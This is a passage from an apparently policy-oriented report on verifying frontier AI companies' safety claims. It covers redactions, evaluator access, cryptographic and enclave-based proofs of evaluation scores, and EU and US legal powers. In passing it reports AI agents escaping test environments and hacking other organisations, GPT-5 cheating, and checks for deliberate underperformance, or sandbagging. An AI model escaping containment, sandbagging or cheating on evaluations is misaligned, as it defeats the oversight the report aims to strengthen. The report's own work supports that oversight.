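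Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, even if nobody could compare them across companies at first. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI. One company's disclosure can therefore make it harder for others to stay silent. But OpenAI chose to publish a curve that showed rapid progress, so its example is weak evidence that a company would volunteer figures that made it look careless or behind.

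### Anthropic's redactions

In October, Anthropic said it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It offered evaluators deep access instead.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is the fullest test of that offer so far. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, but neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

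In the published analysis, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement of about twice the old rate also drew on evidence that readers can't see, so they can't tell how far that evidence should narrow the range. The same goes for METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

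METR quotes, but does not endorse, Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, gave Anthropic a week to supply the full METR report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, called this "a trade-off", and gave one general reason for all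 the redactions.

Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic's response to this second request would be better evidence of its motives than its response to the first. If Anthropic is worried about speeding up other developers, a committee that builds no models could read the report without causing that harm, provided it kept the report secret. Anthropic could still reasonably object that politicians leak, but it would then need to explain why a safer arrangement, such as a technical adviser reading the report in Anthropic's office, wouldn't do.

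Two other details suggest that Anthropic withheld more than its reasons required. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, then on 4 December, the day it refused the committee, Anthropic published some of what it had cut a month earlier. It may have changed its mind because OpenAI had acted first, which would be an understandable commercial calculation.

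The other detail comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No rival could train a better model by learning that the estimate was close to 2, so neither of Anthropic's reasons applies to the omission. It may only have been a clumsy summary, but readers needed the correction because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

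### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

Companies worry that rivals will distill their models, which may not take many examples. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. The model had probably acquired much of the skill in pretraining, and the examples brought it out.

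Developers disagree about when distillation is legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones, and in early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so. Defenders reply that the leading companies use this standard technique to make their own smaller models, and that they trained on other people's writing without asking. Microsoft AI (2026), which built its MAI-Thinking-1 model on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", avoids distillation because it considers imitated abilities quicker to acquire but harder to steer.

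The risk that a rival will train its own model on a model's reasoning, known as distillation, justifies hiding that reasoning from anonymous customers, but hardly from an evaluator that builds no competing models and reads it under contract. Without the reasoning, evaluators would lose useful evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and caught many cases of cheating. METR can publish how often a model cheated, with a few short excerpts, without giving a rival enough text to train on.

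### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's secrecy rules also affect what its employees dare to tell an evaluator. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

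OpenAI said a week later that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also quotes the company as describing a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but didn't say publicly what they had shared.

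*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak adds that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni, another of the three, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

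Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. To judge the case, an outsider would need the written policy, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar exchanges. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could let an independent lawyer read them and report whether the policy was clear and the company applied it consistently.

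The case may affect other employees regardless of what such a lawyer found. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Employees now have an obvious reason to fear for their jobs if they tell METR too much, but they run no comparable risk if they say too little. A company that wants useful evaluations can correct this imbalance by listing in advance what staff can share without permission and naming someone who will answer quickly when they are unsure.

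### Publication, confidential review or company discretion

Supporters of wide publication can point to how quickly outsiders analysed OpenAI's curve. They can also point to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), in which Epoch AI, without disclosed figures, had to rely on estimates and could say only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute. Rival developers can make better estimates because they train such models themselves, so secrecy may hide basic figures from the public more than from competitors.

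The argument against disclosure is that publication can't be undone, and that it helps the least careful developer as much as the most careful. This is convincing for training recipes and attack methods, but much less so for a rounded compute total. Companies also tend to publish the information they lose least by sharing. In its documentation for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, OpenAI gives the exact number of attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Anyone who downloaded the models could have found the first two figures. Without a token count, outsiders can't use the design formula to estimate training compute, because 2 trillion and 20 trillion tokens would give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

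Confidential review lets a verifier examine company secrets without revealing them to competitors. METR's 2025 progress report describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But each additional reader could leak the secrets. If every organisation holding a document has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak rises from 2% with one holder to about 18% with ten. Confidential readers can also become too sympathetic to the company, and the public can't check whether they have.

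A government with only voluntary access can have the same difficulty as a nonprofit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. White's letter nevertheless describes continuing work with the AI Security Institute, so cooperation varies by model and over time.

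Defenders of company discretion argue that only the developer knows which details would help a rival, since even a number that looks unimportant can reveal a successful experiment. Staff may also stop recording their doubts if they expect outsiders to read them, which would leave both the company and its evaluators worse informed. A company that fears losing control of its secrets will probably offer less access. Anthropic might not have shown METR so much without the right to redact it.

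These are good reasons to consult the company before publishing anything, but not to give it the final decision, because the company also gains from hiding its failures and outsiders can't tell which motive was at work. It seems right to publish results, margins of error and anything else that would change a reader's conclusion, and to share recipes and dangerous material only with readers who must keep them confidential. Companies can decide whether to disclose secrets that don't affect the claim.

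### Rules that reduce the conflict

A **tiered report** puts this division into practice, with a public version, a fuller one for evaluators and regulators, and a complete one that stays inside the company. The main danger is that the versions become inconsistent, as Anthropic's did over the factor of 2. To prevent this, the evaluator should read both the public version and the fuller one, and state publicly that the public version leaves out details without changing the conclusion.

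Each narrow redaction should come with a category, a reason and a note on whether any conclusion depends on the missing passage. American courts expect something similar from government agencies that withhold documents under freedom of information law. METR came close to this in November, when it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, so readers will occasionally get only the category.

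**Delayed release** suits commercial secrets because they lose their value over time. At the rates of progress estimated earlier, other developers would match a tenfold efficiency gain in roughly 15 to 25 months. A company could agree to publish redacted commercial secrets after 18 months unless it can show that they are still valuable. Delayed release doesn't suit instructions for making a weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades. It also doesn't help an official who has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

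**Aggregate figures**, such as a total or a range, can be published immediately, but a few together may reveal the secret. If a company publishes training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 trillion training tokens, anyone can use the design formula to calculate that the model has 400 billion active parameters. Publishing the compute as "between 2 and 5 × 10^25" and leaving out the token count would prevent this and still show that the model is above the European threshold and below the American one.

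An **independent judge of redactions** could settle disputes that these rules leave open. Anthropic currently makes the final decision on redactions within the categories it agreed with METR. A judge would read the disputed passage in private, hear both sides and decide within a few days. The judge would need technical help and must have no stake in any developer. One more person would know the secret, but that is a small drawback compared with leaving the decision to the party with the most to hide.

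**Whistleblower protection** is for cases where a company doesn't show the evaluator a problem. American trade secrets law gives employees immunity for telling a government official or a lawyer a secret in confidence, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover a researcher who tells a nonprofit evaluator about a danger that may be legal. A protection designed for AI would name the bodies that employees can approach, including accredited evaluators, and cover serious risks as well as violations of the law.

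### Checking a tenfold efficiency gain

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the AI company Magic claimed that its recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models. Magic says it matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. It then trained with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports beating every public open base model on tests of loss.

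The claim matters to regulators as well as the company's investors. Magic puts the smaller run at about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger run would then be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the European and American thresholds. If the claim is right, regulators need to know that runs this small can produce models this good. But if Magic published the recipe to prove it, many more people could carry out such runs.

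A company in this position could invite an evaluator to train models of several sizes with both the new recipe and a public one, and measure their loss on text written after both sets of training data were collected. Suppose the new recipe matches the public one with an eighth of the compute in the smallest runs and an eleventh in the largest. The evaluator could report that the new recipe is 8 to 11 times more compute-efficient at the sizes tested, and say that it hadn't checked larger ones.

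The evaluator would also need to know where the data came from. Suppose the company used a further 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate part of it with another model. In a comparison like Magic's, total compute would rise from 1.6 × 10^23 to 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the gain would fall from 50 times to about 12 times.

The people involved would then see different things:

| Who | What they see | What they don't see |
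|---|---|---|
| The public and competitors | The baseline, the measure, the range of 8 to 11, the effect of counting synthetic data, rounded compute totals, and a list of redactions | The code, the data and what the company changed |
| Customers | The public report, and the finished model to test for themselves | The recipe |
| The evaluator | Code, data, logs and both sets of comparison runs, on the company's premises | Unrelated research and customers' data |
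| The regulator | The evaluator's full report, exact compute, and an estimate of how many chips a copycat would need | The code, unless it has a specific reason to ask |
| The judge of redactions | Only the passages in dispute | Everything else |

Suppose the company objects to two sentences in the evaluator's draft. The first attributes most of the gain to a new way of filtering data. A rival could use that information, and readers don't need it to understand the result, so the judge lets the company redact the sentence for 18 months. In the second, the evaluator reports that the gain is only a quarter as large when synthetic data is counted. The company correctly argues that this reveals its use of another model, but without the sentence readers would overestimate the gain. The judge orders the company to publish it, without naming the other model or describing what that model wrote.

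## Proving a result without revealing the model

A confidential test usually exposes one side's secrets to the other. If an evaluator sends its questions through the company's interface, the company can record them and train its next model on them. If the company instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, the evaluator could leak them. Cryptography and specialised hardware let the two sides produce a score that outsiders can check while keeping the weights, and sometimes the questions, secret.

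### Committing to a model

The company first makes a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes the model to be tested. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. The company publishes the string before the test and keeps the weights private.

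The evaluator can commit to its questions in the same way, so it can't swap them after seeing the results. It should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who suspected the test came from a particular dataset could hash that dataset and compare the strings.

A model's score depends on more than its weights, so *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) would also have the company commit to its number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing each token. A hash also can't show that two models are nearly the same. If the company compresses the weights or trains the model for another hour, the new hash will look as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would.

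A commitment alone is not evidence of performance, because the company could publish the hash of one model and test another. The verifier also needs evidence that the hashed model produced the score.

### Running the test in protected hardware

One way to do this is with a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer. It uses the key to sign an *attestation*, a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test with four main steps:

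1. The enclave starts from publicly available software, creates a new encryption key and attests to both.
2. The company checks the attestation and sends its weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The evaluator does the same with its questions and scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

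Limiting the output to one score protects the company. The evaluator's scoring code is secret, so it could be written to leak the model's weights. But a score on 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information, which is far too little to carry a useful part of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves couldn't use graphics chips and had limited memory, so the team compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the 48-fold cost difference came from the general-purpose processors, which were about 22 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The enclave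 itself roughly doubled the cost.

At the prototype's speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 2,000-token answers would take nearly 13 days and cost $116. A single attempt at a cyber range using 100 million tokens, an amount AISI has allowed, would take more than 20 months.

The compressed model also scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The signed score is valid only for the version inside the enclave. The enclave can do the compression itself and attest that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testing a weakened copy makes false reassurance more likely.

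Better hardware should remove much of this problem. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began piloting a service for business customers that runs its most powerful models in hardware where OpenAI can't read the prompts. The service is meant to protect customers' data, and an evaluator's secret questions need the same protection.

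A few pilots have tested enclaves for evaluation. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, used them in 2023, although Schnabl and colleagues consider that work hard to generalise or reproduce. Google DeepMind announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. An outsider judging any such pilot should ask who inspected the software in the enclave and which chipmaker both sides had to trust.

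The chipmaker could sign a false attestation, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The parties can repeat the test on chips from different makers and choose which attestation to believe, but a single compromised chip could then leak the weights. Rival governments have even more reason to worry, because existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

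### Proving the score mathematically

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chipmaker. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. For an evaluation, the company would prove a statement such as "the weights with this published hash, given these questions, produce this score".

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each letter is a grid. A checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. Let A be [1 2; 3 4] and B be [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon starts a new row. The true product is [19 22; 43 50]. If the company claims 51 in place of 50 and the checker picks r = (1, 3), the first calculation gives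 (85, 193) and the second gives (85, 196), which exposes the error.

For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, while redoing the calculation directly takes a trillion. A company that can't predict r has almost no chance of passing the check with a false answer. Proof systems apply similar checks to numbers that the company has already committed to, and add random masks so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. They usually take the random choices from a hash of the company's commitments, so anyone can check the proof later.

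*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to prove benchmark results for several kinds of model. Each answer is proved separately, and the proofs can then be combined into one for the overall score, which keeps the individual answers private. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny even in 2024, generating the proof took 46 minutes per token, though checking it took less than three seconds.

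Companies can also prove facts about training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a company commits to its training data and weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. The company can then prove the answer to a question about either, such as whether the data contains a copyrighted work. An evaluator could use the same method to look for test questions in the training data. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering that happens before the company commits to the data.

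Training proofs for language models are still at an early stage. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. A frontier training run uses trillions of tokens, far more than the challenge covered.

Proofs of a model's answers have improved much faster. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve. The table also includes zkLLM, an older system whose timings come from *Towards Verifiable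 AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | One token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB |
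| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16.15 billion are active | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window | About 9 seconds per window, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling a 1,024-token window, and would cost around $5 at $2 an hour. South and colleagues' system would have taken 32 days on one machine to do the same for a model 1.6 million times smaller. Long answers are still expensive to prove because FlashProve does extra work to check every token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

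Sable costs only 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve and Sable also replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers. A proof needs every step to be exact, but AI chips normally round their calculations in ways that vary with the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version of its model did so at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Unless the company sells the whole-number version, its proved score belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers get.

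Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random parts of the calculation that the company actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. Its guarantee is weaker, however. At the default setting, a company could skip nearly half of the computing, or replace nearly half of the tokens, and still pass. Tightening the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. In one demonstration, the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a far faster method, which commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the weights.

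Another disadvantage of zero-knowledge proofs is that the company sees the evaluator's questions, because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. The evaluator can withhold the questions until the company has committed to a model, so the company can't train that model on them, but the evaluator can't safely use them again. An enclave is better for questions that took months to write.

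The checker must also trust the proof software. The FlashProve team used a computer to prove that its protocol is sound, but it has only tested the code that implements it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to trust hardware, sampling for high volumes, and enclaves where the parties will trust the hardware. For frontier models, enclaves therefore look better for long tests with secret questions, if both sides trust the chipmaker, and proofs look better for spot checks.

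### Checking that customers get the tested model

A company could pass a test with one model and then sell a cheaper one. If it serves customers from an enclave, it can attach an attestation containing the model's hash to each reply. South and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't need special hardware, in which customers can challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from the committed model. The company can reply to customers immediately and produce proofs only when challenged.

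Suppose the company secretly uses a weaker model for 5% of replies, and a customer challenges 60 replies at random. If each proof covers the whole reply, the chance of catching at least one substitution is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

A proof that checks one token is less effective, because the weaker model often chooses the same token. If the models choose the same token 80% of the time, each challenge has a 1% chance of exposing a substitution, and the customer needs about 300 challenges for a 95% chance of exposing one. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the company has cut short and doesn't check whether the company chose tokens at random in the way it promised, while Sable checks for both problems.

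Without proofs or attestations, customers can only compare the model's answers with its earlier results. This works well if the company has replaced the model completely. If the tested model scores 60% and the replacement 40%, about 95 questions in each of two tests give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the company sends only a tenth of requests to the weaker model, the average score falls by two points, and an 80% chance of detection requires about 9,500 questions in each test. A company that recognises the questions could also send them all to the better model. Even a real difference may have an innocent cause, such as the filter that BridgeBench found when users thought Fable 5 had become less capable.

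Someone with inside access can do much better. DiFR, a method listed by the research training programme MATS, compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. It distinguished models compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly after two output tokens. But Song points out that such methods require the checker to have the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used to choose the tokens. A regulator could have all of these, unlike an ordinary customer of a closed model.

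### What a proved score leaves open

A valid proof shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the questions are poor, or the company trained the model to underperform on them, the conclusion about the model's capabilities will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

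Secrecy can make a test worse, because evaluators can't read the failed attempts if the enclave releases only a final score. They can develop their prompts beforehand on practice questions that both sides can see, and have the enclave count each type of failure, but this is still a poor substitute for reading the transcripts, especially when a model may be cheating.

Results from tests of AI agents are even harder to prove. An agent runs programs, reads the results and tries again, so a complete proof has to cover the programs as well as the model. South and colleagues found that even a coding test result would be much harder to prove than a multiple-choice score if the model's code were kept private.

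The company also decides which models to submit, so it could have a more capable one that it never declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared models as a separate task, which depends on accounting for the use of known data centres and finding hidden ones. The paper adds that even if a score is verified, the rule it satisfies may not address the danger.

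### An exchange between a company, an evaluator and a regulator

Suppose a company claims that its new model can correctly answer fewer than 30% of an evaluator's 500 secret questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The regulator has accepted 30% as the threshold for extra safeguards.

1. **The evaluator commits to the test.** It adds a random number to the questions and scoring code, and gives the regulator the hash. A biologist working for the regulator reads the questions at the evaluator's office and confirms that they test the right skill.
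2. **The company commits to the model.** It gives the regulator a hash of the weights and settings it plans to sell, using the whole-number version so that it can later prove where replies came from.
3. **The evaluator practises.** It spends two weeks with the same model, with the company's filters off, improving its prompts on questions that it doesn't mind revealing. It then adds the final prompts to the test and updates its hash.
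4. **Both sides inspect the enclave's software.** The company makes sure that nothing except a few totals can leave, and the evaluator makes sure that the enclave will erase the questions. The regulator checks that the software matches the attestation.
5. **The enclave runs the test.** The company and the evaluator upload their encrypted files, and the enclave compares them with the hashes. It reports 100 correct answers, 12 refusals, 8 crashes and 380 wrong answers, and the chip signs the result.
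6. **The regulator interprets the result.** The score is 20%. If the model would have answered correctly in all 20 cases where it refused or crashed, the score would be 24%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching about 28%. The regulator accepts that the model is below the threshold on this test, but asks the evaluator to explain how thorough its practice phase was.
7. **The regulator checks the product.** After the release, it collects 300 replies through anonymous accounts and asks the company to prove one random token from each. At FlashProve's speed, with windows of 1,024 tokens, this takes one H100 about 46 minutes.

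The company hasn't seen the 500 questions, the evaluator hasn't seen the weights, and the regulator can check the signature and the proofs without seeing either. All three still have to trust the chipmaker for step 5. If the company can't prove one of the 300 tokens, the regulator can demand the server's records for that reply. If the company retrains the model a month later, the new hash won't match the proofs, so the company will have to submit the new version for testing.

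## Legal duties and powers to verify

Few regulators can compel AI developers to cooperate with verification. The European Commission can now test a model without its developer's consent. American state laws mostly require companies to publish documents about themselves, and the federal government relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this group, and the Commission can add a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities. Developers can argue that their model shouldn't be included.

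The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't require outsiders to do the evaluating. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the code's process, or they search properly and find nobody suitable. Companies may use the second exception often because there are so few expert evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

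The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. To check a claim, it can proceed in stages:

1. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. It can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces this provision.
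3. It can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so: the documents were insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access and giving misleading answers are both grounds for a fine.

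The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the tests work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have, which is more than any of OpenAI's embedded assessors received. It can also make the developer switch off logging to keep the test questions secret. In urgent cases where it has initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

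The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have had such contracts. The regulation doesn't ban experts with any of these ties, so the Commission can still appoint these evaluators if it judges them independent enough. Developers can object to an expert but can't choose one.

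Experts must keep business secrets confidential and have adequate security. If the Commission opens proceedings, it must also protect confidential information in its files. The public may therefore learn that a company broke the rules without seeing much of the evidence.

### How far research and internal testing are exempt

The first serious use of these powers concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. If the replies are also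 inadequate, the office will have grounds to test the models itself.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

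Three arguments could support the Commission:

- The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model that it already sold, the exemption wouldn't cover that model.
- The Act's introductory text expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. A company that sells one risky model may therefore have to account for how it develops and tests the next version.
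- The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real computers.

The first argument is the strongest where the facts support it. The second is the most important for verification, because if it fails, the Commission will have full powers over the models that companies sell but much weaker powers over models they use only internally, which may be more capable. The third looks weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these incidents were accidental.

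### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

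| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

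Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares how the three laws treat audits and whistleblowers. The information on the Illinois fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. In California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek the fines.

California's law covers any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it requires release reports only for models above that threshold. This leaves a large gap, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not need a report.

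California also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a rule against false safety claims. Suppose a company says its model can't help a novice make a weapon, and an outside test later shows that it can. The attorney general could sue, but the company would escape liability if it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The outcome would probably depend on how hard the company's own testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance.

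None of these laws gives a state anything like the Commission's power to test a model. But they do cover developers' internal use of their models, which the AI Act does not clearly do. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the frameworks that companies publish in Illinois must cover internal use too.

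### What the Illinois audit will check

Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and access, and for publishing the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

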